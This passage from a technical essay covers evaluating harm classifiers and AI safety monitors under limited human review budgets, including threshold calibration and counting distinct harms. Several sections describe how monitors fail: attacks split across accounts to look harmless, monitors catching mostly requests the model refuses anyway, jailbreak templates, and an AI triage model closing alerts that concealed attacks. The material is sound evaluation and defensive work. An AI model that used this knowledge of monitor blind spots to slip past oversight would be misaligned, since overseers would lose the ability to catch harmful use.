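Here that gives (50 + 40 × 20/200) / 100, or 54%. Without such a rule, the result depends on how the software orders tied conversations. If the test file lists its harmful conversations first and the sorting routine leaves ties in their original order, the same model appears to have a sensitivity of 70%.

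Gulati and Wunder use this formula for all their results. One of their scores, the probability a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct, took only 137 distinct values over 1,319 answers. At a 5% review budget, two answers were tied at the cutoff, but at other budgets as many as 56 were tied. The size of the tie is therefore worth checking at the budget being used.

Scores can also change between runs. In Tuzhykov's test of a commercial message-screening service, decisions on 3.2% of 2,332 cases differed across three identical runs. Cases nearest the cutoff for a queue are presumably the most likely to move in and out of it.

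### Daily queues and pooled queues

Reviewers usually work through a queue each day, while developers tend to evaluate a whole week or month at once. Sensitivity measured in these two ways can differ when harm comes in bursts. Suppose all of the service's traffic arrives on five working days and reviewers read 40 conversations each day. A fraud campaign produces 60 harmful conversations on Monday, and each of the other four days has 10.

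| | Harmful conversations | Found among the 40 read | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 | 24 | 40% | 60% |
| Each other day | 10 | 9 | 90% | 22.5% |
| Whole week | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30% |
| Average of the five days | | | 80% | 30% |

The average of the daily sensitivities is 80%, although reviewers found only 60% of the week's harms, because Monday had three fifths of the harms but counts for only a fifth of the average. Daily precision can be averaged safely because its denominator, the number of flags, is 40 every day. The Fraud Detection Handbook can therefore average precision over seven days, which gives 29%. Sensitivity for the same week should be calculated from the total counts. The model found 204 of 385 frauds, or 53%.

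Daily queues also lower the maximum sensitivity a classifier can reach. On Monday reviewers can find at most 40 of the 60 harmful conversations, so even a perfect classifier would find only 80 of the week's 100. Ranking the whole week's traffic together would let it find all 100, but reviewers can't do this because on Monday they don't know how high Friday's scores will be. An evaluation should divide the data into the same periods as the real queue and carry unread flags over to the next day only if reviewers do.

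Bursts of flags are worst when the review budget is very small. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if one incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers reading about 50 transcripts a week would need years to clear them, though a company could presumably speed up the review in an emergency.

### How much harm remains unread

Sensitivity describes the harms that reviewers find. A manager may care more about the conversations that nobody read, and how many of those are harmful. The answer follows directly from sensitivity. Out of $N$ units, $\pi N$ are harmful, and reviewers miss a share $1-s$ of them, which leaves $\pi N(1-s)$ unread harms. If reviewers read a share $b$ of all units, $N(1-b)$ units remain unread. Dividing the first by the second gives

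$$\text{harm rate among unread units} = \pi\,\frac{1-s}{1-b}.$$

For A, the rate is 0.001 × 0.40 / 0.998, or 0.0401%, which matches a direct count of 40 harmful conversations among 99,800 unread ones. If reviewers chose 200 conversations at random, $s$ would equal $b$ on average and the rate would stay at 0.1%.

Gulati and Wunder prove that the formula holds exactly for any ranking. They conclude that sensitivity and the residual rate are not independent evidence, because either one determines the other once prevalence and the share reviewed are fixed. A developer who reports that a new classifier raises sensitivity and lowers the harm rate in unread traffic is therefore describing a single improvement.

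The residual rate is also a poor basis for comparing services, because it depends heavily on prevalence. With no reviewers at, all the invented service could still truthfully claim that 99.9% of unread conversations were harmless. In experiments by Gulati and Wunder, one method raised sensitivity at 5% review by 22.5 percentage points for a model that got 6.1% of answers wrong, and by 10.7 points for another that got 17.8% wrong. The residual rate fell by 1.44 points for the first model and by 2.01 for the second, despite the second's smaller gain in sensitivity, because its wrong answers were more common.

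"Unread" in this formula includes flagged conversations that reviewers never reached. When a classifier flags more conversations than reviewers can handle, calculating the rate only over unflagged conversations leaves out the unread ones most likely to be harmful.

### One point, several budgets, or an area

If the review budget is settled, a single operating point is enough. At 2 flags per 1,000, A has a sensitivity of 60%, and its performance at 10 per 1,000 doesn't affect what reviewers will find. The table of five budgets above is more useful when the budget may change or readers work at services with different budgets. It also shows that A is better for a small team and the loose classifier for a large one, with the switch somewhere between 200 and 400 flags.

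Gulati and Wunder found a similar dependence on the review budget when they compared the "yes" probability with a trained probe. At 5% review, the probe caught more errors in all six combinations of model and dataset. At 10%, it was still ahead in all six, but in two the margin of error included zero. At 20%, two of the three models showed no clear difference on the easier dataset. Anyone who saw only the 5% results would overestimate the probe's value to a team with more reviewers.

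A curve of sensitivity against flags per 1,000 conversations shows the results for every budget. A logarithmic horizontal axis spreads out the few budgets that are realistic for a service, which would otherwise be crowded at the left edge. Readers have to estimate values by eye, so the plot should come with a table of the main budgets. A related plot, the FROC curve, counts distinct harms and puts only false flags on the horizontal axis.

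The area under the whole curve is nearly the same thing as AUROC. Moving down the ranking by a small share of the traffic, $db$, takes in some harmful units and some harmless ones, so $db = \pi\,ds + (1-\pi)\,df$. Adding up $s$ over all budgets from 0 to 1 then gives

$$\text{average sensitivity over all budgets} = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\times\text{AUROC}.$$

At a prevalence of 0.1%, AUROC is almost exactly the average sensitivity over every possible review budget. With Qwen2.5 7B on the easier dataset, Gulati and Wunder measured an AUROC of 0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the "yes" probability, a difference that could be due to chance. But with 5% reviewed, the probe caught 43 of the 107 errors and the "yes" probability caught 33.

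Partial area under the ROC curve is a compromise. It averages sensitivity only up to a chosen false-positive rate, which suits a service whose budget varies from week to week below some maximum. The raw area is hard to read, since with a cap of 0.2% it cannot exceed 0.002. Dividing it by the cap turns it into an average sensitivity. If straight lines join the points given above for the two classifiers, the results are:

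| False-positive rates included | A | Loose classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2% | 50% | 42% |
| 0 to 1% | 64% | 73% |

Which classifier scores higher depends on the cap, so a developer should choose the cap before seeing the results. The average also hides how the classifiers compare at the cap itself. At exactly 0.2%, the loose classifier finds 67 harms and A finds 62, yet A has the larger area. Because the cap limits false positives, partial area doesn't correspond to a budget of total flags. A developer who knows the review budget has little reason to prefer partial area to sensitivity at that budget.

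### Payment fraud at four budgets

AI agents can now pay for services without a person approving each payment. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, built a test of whether software can spot fraud in such payments. It has 20 classes of fraud, from payments over an agent's limit to sellers who charge more than their listed price. The traffic is synthetic, though its prices and failure rates come from real payment data. The unit is a session, meaning a series of actions by one agent. Refitting the same set of detectors to four budgets gave these pooled results:

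| Review budget | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The same detectors caught 26% or 69% of the fraud, depending on how many flags they could raise. Increasing the flag budget from 5% to 10% brought no gain, possibly because of ties. The risk scores take few distinct values, so a larger budget sometimes allows no new usable threshold.

These are limits on the false-positive rate, although Srivastava and Paul call them review budgets. They set the thresholds using only clean sessions. At the 10% setting, the detectors flagged 6.5% of 1,821 clean test sessions. They also flagged 99% of 533 sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice, some of which also contained fraud, and about 248 of the 646 remaining fraudulent sessions. Reviewers would have received nearly 900 of the 3,000 sessions, or 30%. Fraud and accidental loss would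 be much rarer in most real traffic, so the share of all sessions flagged would be close to the share of clean sessions flagged. But even a 1% false-positive rate means 10 false flags per 1,000 clean sessions, five times the invented service's entire budget.

At the 10% setting, the detectors caught 248 of 646 fraudulent sessions, a sensitivity of 38%. The pooled figure of 44% presumably comes from a different mix of sessions. The mix matters because sensitivity varied widely between classes of fraud. The detectors caught more than 88% of the fraud in five classes, but in eight others they flagged fraudulent sessions no more often than clean ones. Each class had only about 30 sessions, so these figures are rough. The detectors would give almost no benefit to a service that mainly faced overcharging sellers, because their sensitivity for that class was 3%.

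Srivastava and Paul set a second, stricter threshold, above which the software refuses a payment. They aimed to refuse at most 1% of clean sessions, but in two of three repetitions the software refused 1.5% and 1.9% because many clean sessions tied for the highest score. Any threshold above that score would have refused nothing.

A budget also applies to the whole queue, however many detectors feed it. When Srivastava and Paul gave each of seven detectors its own 10% budget, the detectors together sent 47% of sessions to review. The researchers therefore set one threshold on the combined score. Reviewing individual payments would still be impractical, because at an assumed $1 each, a review costs 143 times the median payment of $0.007. They suggest reviewing an agent once enough evidence has built up against it.

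### Precision at assumed prevalences

Tuzhykov's test set, SITO, illustrates another way of adapting results to a reader's circumstances. He kept the vendor's threshold and recalculated precision for prevalences of 5 and 10% as well as the 1% discussed earlier. For social engineering (92.5% of harmful and 4.3% of harmless messages flagged), the results are as follows, with the cautious bound again taken from the pessimistic end of each margin of error:

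| Prevalence | Flags per 1,000 messages | Precision at the observed rates | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52 | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 87 | 53% | 32% |
| 10% | 131 | 71% | 50% |

Precision was 95.7% on the test set, where half of the messages were harmful. Across all six categories, the cautious bound ranges from 32% to 57% at a prevalence of 5% and from 50% to 73% at 10%. A platform that knows roughly how common harm is in its traffic can use the matching row to see whether most flags will be correct.

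The threshold is the same in every row, so the number of flags varies. A platform whose reviewers can read only 2 messages per 1,000 cannot use any of these rows. It also can't calculate a row for itself from the published results, because the vendor treats the service's response to each case as confidential. The test is also too small to measure sensitivity at 2 flags per 1,000, because it has only 117 harmless messages in this category, and a single false flag among them is a rate of 0.9%, or about 9 per 1,000.

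As with the payment detectors, overall sensitivity depends on the mix of cases. The service flagged 95% of messages written by perpetrators but only 64% of reports by third parties about harm in progress, though Tuzhykov did not use the settings that the vendor offers for such reports. Language models wrote all of the test messages. Sensitivity was 94% and 90% on cases from the two models that wrote most of the set, but the service caught only 19 of 28 harmful cases (68%) in a small set from a third model. The overall figures may therefore be too high for messages that people write.

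## Counting distinct harms instead of flags

The invented service's 100 harmful conversations do not come from 100 separate schemes. Someone may return to the same plan on five evenings, and a fraud ring may need dozens of conversations to write its letters. A distinct harm is one harmful event or undertaking, however many conversations it produces. The service's week contains 40 of them:

| Size of the harm | Distinct harms | Harmful conversations | Conversations that A flags | Harms with at least one flag |
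|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 30 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Five conversations | 9 | 45 | 26 | 7 |
| One campaign of 25 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 100 | 60 | 17 |

Among the nine middle-sized harms, A flags four conversations in each of five harms, three in each of two, and none in the other two. Its sensitivity is 60% by conversation but 42.5% by distinct harm (17 of 40). A misses 21 of the 30 smallest harms, but its 25 flags on one campaign raise the per-conversation figure and obscure those misses.

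A classifier with 60% sensitivity by conversation could have anywhere from 20% to 100% sensitivity by harm. Its sixty flagged conversations could cover as few as 8 of these harms (the campaign and seven of the middle ones) or all 40.

Counting conversations gives each harm a weight equal to its size. Let harm $h$ have $n_h$ conversations, let $s_h$ be the share of them that the classifier flags, and let bars denote averages over harms. Then

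$$\frac{\sum_h n_h s_h}{\sum_h n_h} - \bar{s} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(n, s)}{\bar{n}}.$$

A's average share $\bar{s}$ is 38%, so the gap is 22 points. The gap comes entirely from A doing better on large harms than on small ones, and it would be zero for a classifier that did equally well on both.

The choice hardly mattered in one study of medical notes. *CARE* (2026) describes software that points out important sentences missing from an AI summary of a patient's notes. Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, and 19.9% of the sentences repeat something from earlier in the same hospital stay. The software missed 9.1% of omissions when each sentence was judged separately, and 8.7% when showing any copy of an omitted sentence counted as catching it. The rates are close, probably because the software made the same decision on 92.9% of duplicate pairs.

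### What makes several conversations one harm

The service should define what counts as a distinct harm before it scores any classifier, because the definition affects the result. Suppose someone looks at A's flags and then decides that the campaign was really five linked frauds of five conversations each. There are now 44 harms, A catches 21, and its sensitivity rises from 42.5% to 47.7%.

Merging flags with identical text can combine unrelated harms. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of how users mistreat chatbots, found that 37.4% of flagged messages exactly repeated an earlier flagged message. Attempts to talk a model out of its rules accounted for 6,403 flags but only 2,199 distinct texts, and a single template accounted for 191 flags. Such templates circulate online, so those 191 flags could come from 191 people with different aims.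 Merging them makes sense for counting how many tricks a classifier recognises, but not for counting how many people were trying to cause harm.

Merging by resemblance can instead count separate incidents as one. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected social-media posts about AI systems misbehaving and used software to group posts about the same incident. If one post resembled a second, and the second resembled a third, the software could group all three even though the first and third described different events. People therefore read every group of three or more posts. They accepted a group as one incident if the posts were within a few days of each other, named the same product and action, and agreed on details such as the user or company. They treated posts weeks apart, different companies or a total span of more than 60 days as signs of a false merger.

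A workable rule for the invented service might treat conversations as one harm if they come from the same account, pursue the same aim and fall within 30 days of each other. Conversations from different accounts would need a shared detail, such as a payment address or an intended victim, to count as one harm. Whoever applies the rule should not know which conversations the classifier flagged.

Grouping can also save labelling work. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) describes a 2022 text search contest in which judges labelled one passage from each group of near-duplicates and the organisers copied that label to the rest. This is riskier for conversations grouped by account, since someone planning a fraud may also ask for recipes. Even near-identical texts can have different labels. In the medical notes, duplicate pairs had the same importance label 93.6% of the time.

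### When a flag counts as a catch

With the list of harms fixed, the service needs a rule for matching flags to them. Research on AI systems that review scientific papers has worked on the same problem, because one review may make a criticism three times and another may express it in different words. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) removes duplicates from the list of issues that human reviewers raised, then counts an issue as found if at least one AI comment matches it closely enough. In the service's terms, let $M_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that flag $i$ concerns harm $j$, and let $J$ be the number of distinct harms. Then

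$$\text{sensitivity to distinct harms} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_i M_{ij} \ge \tau\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The study sets the threshold $\tau$ at 0.70. Because of the maximum, a second flag on the same harm adds nothing. The share of flags that match something is a different quantity: 30% for A, compared with its 42.5% of harms found.

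Counting distinct harms requires a rule for partial matches. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) calls two criticisms an exact match if fixing one would fix the other, a partial match if they belong to the same family of problem but differ in scope, and related if they are on neighbouring topics. Only exact and partial matches count. In a check of the matching, 59% of the errors involved one criticism that combined the other's complaint with further demands. A vague flag such as "suspicious financial activity" could similarly be credited with catching almost any fraud on the account.

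How strict the rule is can matter more than which system is being tested. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the human criticisms if they only had to address the same part of the paper, but 46.3% if they also had to make the same criticism. Similarly, the service may flag the right account for the wrong reason. A reviewer checking a conversation for self-harm may notice a fraud, or may find no self-harm and close the conversation. The flag should count only if the reviewer would see the relevant material and have reason to act on it.

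Language models can do the matching, but when few pairs match, many of the matches they report will be false, just as many flags are false when harms are rare. The model that Kim and colleagues used recognised 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching ones. Only about 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers matched, so roughly half of the matches the model reported between them would have been wrong, and the team corrected its totals for these errors. The problem would be worse for the service, because a smaller share of its pairs match. Comparing A's 200 flags with 40 harms gives 8,000 pairs, of which 60 match. A model with the same error rates would find 52 of the 60 and add about 254 false matches, enough to make nearly every harm look caught. Comparing only pairs from the same account and period would remove most of the false matches, and people could check the remaining matches.

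The service also has to decide how much of a harm the classifier must flag. A's flags give four different answers:

| What counts | Caught | Out of | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| A harm with at least one flagged conversation | 17 | 40 | 42.5% |
| Each harm in proportion to the share flagged | 15.2 | 40 | 38% |
| A harm with every conversation flagged | 10 | 40 | 25% |

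The second row is right if one flag leads a reviewer to open the whole account and stop the scheme. If reviewers act only on the flagged conversation, the proportional count is closer to the harm they prevent. The last row suits harms where one missed conversation can do all the damage. It also favours small harms, since a classifier has to flag only one conversation to catch a harm that spans a single conversation.

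### The FROC curve and lung nodules

Radiologists have faced this problem for decades. A scan may contain no tumour or several, and detection software marks suspicious places instead of classifying the whole scan. An ordinary ROC curve doesn't work here because there is no natural number of harmless places to divide the false marks by. The FROC curve (free-response receiver operating characteristic) therefore plots the fraction of distinct tumours found against the average number of false marks per scan, which can exceed 1.

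Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016), in *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*, describe a widely used example, the LUNA16 contest. Competitors' software looked for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, in 888 chest CT scans that four radiologists had already marked. The organisers merged marks from different radiologists if they lay closer together than the sum of their radii, and averaged their positions and diameters. They then kept nodules of at least 3 mm that three or more radiologists had marked, which left 1,186 targets. Keeping those marked by at least one radiologist would have given 2,290, and requiring all four to agree would have given 777.

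The software gives each of its marks a position and a score. The scoring rules are:

- A mark finds a nodule if it lies within the nodule's radius of its centre.
- If several marks find the same nodule, only the one with the highest score counts.
- A mark on an "irrelevant finding" drops out of the analysis. These findings are nodules that only one or two radiologists marked, nodules smaller than 3 mm and other abnormalities of the lung.
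- Every other mark is a false positive.

Lowering the score threshold traces out the curve, and resampling the data gives its margin of error. For a single overall result, the organisers average the sensitivity $S$ at seven rates of false positives per scan:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{r} S(r), \qquad r \in \left\{\tfrac18, \tfrac14, \tfrac12, 1, 2, 4, 8\right\}.$$

Each rate is double the one before, and four of the seven allow at most one false positive per scan. Strict thresholds therefore get far more weight than they would if the rates were evenly spaced from 0 to 8. Setio and colleagues combined the leading entries and found over 95% of nodules at fewer than one false positive per scan.

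The same seven rates would be too high for a service that reviews conversations. LUNA16 averages more than one nodule per scan, while the invented service has one distinct harm per 2,500 conversations. Even the lowest rate, an eighth of a false flag per conversation, would mean 12,500 false flags a week. The service could instead average sensitivity at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 false flags per 1,000 conversations. At its operating point, A has 42.5% sensitivity and 1.4 false flags per 1,000 conversations.

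This point accounts for only 157 of A's 200 flags: the 17 that first catch a harm and the 140 false ones. The other 43 are repeat flags on harms already caught. Under LUNA16's rules, they would not affect the classifier's score, but reviewers would still have to deal with them. Duplicates are less of a problem on a scan, where a radiologist can see two adjacent marks at a glance. LUNA16 also keeps only the 100 highest-scoring marks on each scan. A FROC curve for a review queue should therefore show the total number of flags at each point, or use total flags as the horizontal axis.

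Discarding marks on irrelevant findings makes sense in a nodule-detection contest, because radiologists disagree about what a nodule is and another abnormality may matter for a different diagnosis. But a service that excluded borderline conversations from its false-positive count would understate its reviewers' workload. The service could exclude these conversations from the sensitivity calculation and still count the flags on them.

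False positives also need checking, because a flag with no match on the service's list may be a harm that nobody had listed. Four expert readers later confirmed that the best LUNA16 system had found nodules the original radiologists missed. In Jin's study, an audit of 200 AI criticisms that matched nothing in the official reviews found that many were legitimate.

### Giving each patient an equal say

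An ordinary FROC curve gives a patient with three nodules three times the influence of a patient with one. Schultheiss, Schmette and colleagues (2021), in *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data*, describe a weighted alternative, wAFROC, in which the weights of each patient's lesions add up to 1. Suppose there are $K$ patients with lesions, patient $k$ has $L_k$ of them, and the mark on lesion $l$ has score $z_{kl}$. At threshold $\zeta$, weighted sensitivity is

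$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{L_k} W_{kl}\,\mathbf{1}[z_{kl}\ge\zeta], \qquad \sum_{l=1}^{L_k} W_{kl}=1.$$

With equal weights, each nodule in a patient with three counts for a third. The horizontal axis also changes to show the share of lesion-free patients with at least one false mark, so ten false marks on one such patient count the same as one false mark.

Schultheiss and colleagues used this method to compare nine radiologists and two neural networks on 201 artificial X-rays containing 370 nodules. About a third of the X-rays with nodules had three each, and these contained half of the nodules. One network, RetinaNet, found 268 nodules and made 66 false marks. The other, U-Net, found 256 and made 279 false marks. Their unweighted sensitivity was similar, at 72% and 69%. At thresholds where a fifth of the nodule-free X-rays had a false mark, weighted sensitivity was 71% for RetinaNet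 and 41% for U-Net. Most of this gap must come from U-Net's false marks, which require a stricter threshold. The comparison is rough because only 20 of the X-rays had no nodules, so a fifth of them is four.

If we treat each distinct harm as a patient and each of its conversations as a lesion, the formula gives A's proportional sensitivity of 38%. The service could also weight each account equally, so that one user with six separate schemes would not dominate the result. Neither choice accounts for some harms being worse than others, so severity needs separate weights.

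### What duplicates cost a reviewer

Suppose that each of the 40 harms comes from a different account and the 140 false flags come from 140 other accounts. Merging flags by account turns A's 200 flags into 157 cases. The campaign's 25 flags become one case, which saves 24 reviews, and the 26 flags on middle-sized harms become seven cases, which saves another 19. The total saving is 43 reviews, more than a fifth of the budget.

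Another 43 reviews further down A's ranking would find only about one harmful conversation, because the next 200 contain five. The time may be better spent reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

Precision falls from 30% when counting flags to 11% when counting cases (17 of 157), although the classifier hasn't changed. The saving in reviews assumes that a reviewer can settle a case after reading one conversation. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate intrusion detectors, cautions that alert counts measure workload but not analysts' time. A reviewer who has to read all 25 conversations in the campaign saves little time by having them in one case.

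Banks have a standard measure for this kind of queue, called card precision at $k$. An investigator who phones a cardholder can check all of the card's recent payments in one call, so several fraudulent payments on one card count as one discovery. As described in the Fraud Detection Handbook, the measure scores each card by its most suspicious payment, takes the $k$ highest-scoring cards and reports the share that are compromised. Later days' rankings leave out cards that investigators have already found to be compromised. To use the same measure, the invented service would rank accounts by their most suspicious conversation and count the harmful accounts among the top 200.

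*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counts attacks, alerts and dossiers separately in a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. It measures sensitivity per attack and precision per alert. A dossier is what an analyst opens, and it contains all alerts on one entity, such as a person or a device, within 24 hours.

Changing the unit of the daily limit from false alerts to dossiers reversed the ranking of two detection methods. Flat fusion, which adds up weak warning signs about each entity, found 63% of attacks within a limit of ten false alerts a day, compared with 52% for a set of carefully tuned rules. When analysts instead worked through the ten highest-scoring dossiers each day, flat fusion found 21% and the rules found 25%. Repeated dossiers for the same attack may be part of the reason, since flat fusion opened 2.2 dossiers per detected attack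 and the rules opened 1.2. But they can't be the whole reason, because graph fusion, which also passes suspicion between linked entities, opened 4.3 dossiers per attack and still found the most attacks on both measures, with 71% and 46%.

These shares would differ on a real network, because the simulation has about 35 attacks a day among 200 people, so most dossiers contain an attack. Canale expects that at a realistic attack rate, false dossiers would take up the reviewers' day unless alerts on linked entities were merged into incidents, which he did not try. Merging by account also misses links between accounts. If the invented campaign had used 25 accounts with one conversation each, merging would save only 19 reviews and leave 181 cases.

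### When repetition is useful

One argument for keeping duplicates is that repetition signals importance, and Kim and colleagues' data offer some support for this. Experts gave their highest significance rating to 63.5% of the AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also made, compared with 57.6% of those that no human had made. One AI reviewer repeated 26.9% of all human criticisms, but 36.3% of those that experts had judged correct, significant and well supported. Removing every duplicate before ranking the criticisms would lose this information.

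The value of repetition as evidence depends on its source. About 21% of pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers, so agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence that a point matters. Redundancy was also among experts' five most common complaints about the AI reviews. A's 25 flags on one campaign are more like agreement between AI reviewers, because they come from one classifier and perhaps from one suspicious phrase that recurs in all 25 conversations. The flags do show that the campaign is large, which is a good reason to read it early.

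Duplicate alerts can also protect against later mistakes. In Canale's recommended system, a language model could close some alerts before analysts saw them. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of the 25 attacks it could have hidden still had at least one open alert. In three new simulations, however, four attacks were left with no open alerts. If the system had merged each attack's alerts into one before the model saw them, a single wrong decision could have hidden the attack.

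The invented service can get both benefits by merging flags in the queue and showing the number of flags beside each case. Reviewers then open the campaign once but know that it involves 25 conversations. A second reviewer could check any large case that the first one dismisses. Sensitivity by distinct harm should still be the main measure of the classifier, since flagging the same scheme repeatedly could otherwise improve the result.

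### Harms that no single conversation reveals

Each of the 40 harms in the example includes at least one conversation that a reviewer would recognise as harmful, but some harmful projects include none. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) studies cyberattacks that people divide among many accounts or conversations so that each one looks harmless. Its monitor groups related material from different users and sends only the few suspicious groups to a language model, which reads each group as a whole. In the paper's tests, this monitor caught more of the attacks, and caught them earlier, than a comparable one that read each transcript separately. A determined attacker could still hide evidence and complete part of the task.

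Sensitivity by conversation leaves such harms out of both its numerator and its denominator. If the service had two more of them, neither including a conversation that is harmful on its own, A's sensitivity by conversation would remain 60%. Its sensitivity by distinct harm would fall to 17 of 42, or 40.5%, but only if someone had found the two harms and added them to the list.

Schemes split across several conversations also need a stricter matching rule. A flag on one harmless-looking piece should not count as a catch, because a reviewer would probably dismiss it. The service could count a catch only when the reviewer receives enough of the pieces together to recognise the scheme. Each item in the review queue would then be a group of conversations, and a false alarm would be a group with no shared harmful purpose.

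### Requests that the model refused

Evaluators also have to decide whether a harm counts only if it succeeds. If a user asks for help with a weapon and the model refuses, a flag on that conversation arguably catches no harm. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, argues that the flags that matter are those on requests the model would answer, and shows that monitors are worst at catching these requests.

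Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared versions of each that stated the same aim with varying explicitness. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, replied to each version eight times, and a request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in their most explicit wording and 340 in their least explicit wording. Karne then tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. On the least explicit versions, the monitors caught refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

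Llama Guard 3 had the largest ratio, flagging 26% of refused requests and 4% of answered ones. gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest, with 63% and 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. But in the middle wording, it flagged refused requests at 2.0 times the rate of answered ones. Overall figures hide the problem because refused requests usually outnumber answered ones. In the middle wording, Qwen3Guard flagged 89% of all requests but 69% of the 71 that the model answered. Karne attributes the pattern to a weakness shared by the models and the monitors, which both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm.

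The argument is convincing for a monitor that only blocks replies, since blocking a refusal changes nothing. But a flag on a refused request can also lead human reviewers to the account of someone who may try again. If the refused attempt and a later, successful one belong to the same undertaking, the service's definition counts them as one distinct harm, and reviewers can catch it from a flag on either. Karne tested requests one at a time, so his results don't show how often a flagged refusal would lead reviewers to an answered request.

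The service can avoid the dispute by reporting one figure for failed attempts and another for harms the model helped with. Suppose the model refused every request in 12 of the 40 harms and gave some help in the other 28. If A caught 8 of the 12, or 67%, then it caught only 9 of the 28, or 32%.

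## Setting a threshold that keeps to the budget

Classifier A's figures assume a threshold at which it raises exactly 200 flags a week. The service has to choose that threshold before the week begins, using conversations it has already scored, so the classifier may raise many more or many fewer than 200 flags that week.

### Why the test data should not choose the threshold

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmless test conversations and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, so that only a higher score raises a flag. This guarantees a false-positive rate of zero on the test, however good or bad the classifier is. But a new harmless conversation is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in a ranking with those 1,000, so it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring above them all and being flagged. On the invented service, that comes to about 100 false flags a week.

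The flattery gets worse if the developer also tries several prompts or scoring rules and keeps the one that does best on the test. A sounder order of work is:

1. Fit the classifier, including its prompt and its rule for combining message scores, on one set of data.
2. Score a separate set of harmless units and choose the threshold from those scores. This step is calibration.
3. Freeze everything.
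4. Run the frozen classifier once on a third set.
5. Report the budget aimed at, the false-positive rate that resulted, and the sensitivity.

The sets must not share units, but in one public dataset that Gao used, 207 of the 969 requests in the official test set also appeared in the training set. The invented service should split its data by account, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

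Calibration also has to use the same unit the service uses to count false alarms, because a longer unit gives the classifier more chances to raise one. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance. The monitor missed its false-alarm target when calibrated on separate time windows but met it when calibrated on whole trajectories.

*CURA* (2026), on alarms for agents that operate a computer, sets false-alarm budgets of 5%, 10% and 20% and reports actual rates of 2.4%, 6.6% and 15.9%, with sensitivities of 28%, 42% and 61%. Reporting the actual rate beside each budget is the right format, but these figures come from applying the thresholds to the same runs used to calibrate them. They show how cautious the thresholds are, and a test on new runs could give different rates.

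### A threshold with a stated confidence

Even with separate calibration data, a threshold that uses the whole budget on that data can exceed it on new traffic. If the limit is 0.14%, A's false-positive rate, a threshold that flags exactly 14 of 10,000 harmless calibration conversations has a 57% chance of exceeding that limit on new traffic. The service needs some margin, and a rule based on ranks gives the right amount.

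Let $m$ be the number of independent harmless units in the calibration set, and sort their scores from the highest down. Call the $r$-th highest score $T_r$, and flag only units that score above it. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false-positive rate, and let $c$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all harmless traffic exceeds. The threshold is too low only if $T_r$ lies below $c$, which requires that fewer than $r$ of the $m$ calibration scores exceed $c$. Each of them does so with probability $\alpha$, so their number follows a binomial distribution:

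$$\Pr(\text{false-positive rate above } \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j}.$$

The service picks the largest $r$ that keeps this sum at or below $\delta$, the risk of failure it will accept. The false-positive rate then stays at or below $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$. Tied scores only make the rule more conservative, because a score equal to the threshold does not raise a flag. Gao uses this rule and credits it to statisticians who published it in 2018.

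The strictest choice is $r = 1$, the highest calibration score. The sum is then $(1-\alpha)^m$, and setting it to at most $\delta$ gives the smallest usable calibration set:

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence, a limit of 10% needs 29 harmless units, a limit of 5% needs 59, and A's 0.14% needs about 2,140. A calibration set of the minimum size yields a threshold, but a very strict one. On average, a share $r/(m+1)$ of harmless traffic will score above it, so more calibration data lets the service use more of its budget:

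| Harmless calibration conversations | Rank of the threshold ($r$) | Average false flags a week (limit 140) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,140 | 1 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 121 | 121 |

Reviewers don't need to read most of the 10,000 conversations. A random 10,000 from the service's traffic contain about ten harmful ones, which probably score near the top. These have to be removed, because otherwise the eighth-highest score could easily belong to one of them, and the threshold would be far too strict. Reviewers can find them by reading from the highest score down until they have found eight harmless conversations, which takes about 18 readings at most.

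Split conformal calibration needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the chance of a false alarm to $\alpha$ on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but the threshold from any particular set may produce a higher rate. It needs at least 19 harmless units for a limit of 5% and 714 for 0.14%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) applies the method to images that show fire or smoke, so it limits the miss rate but does not control the false-alarm rate.

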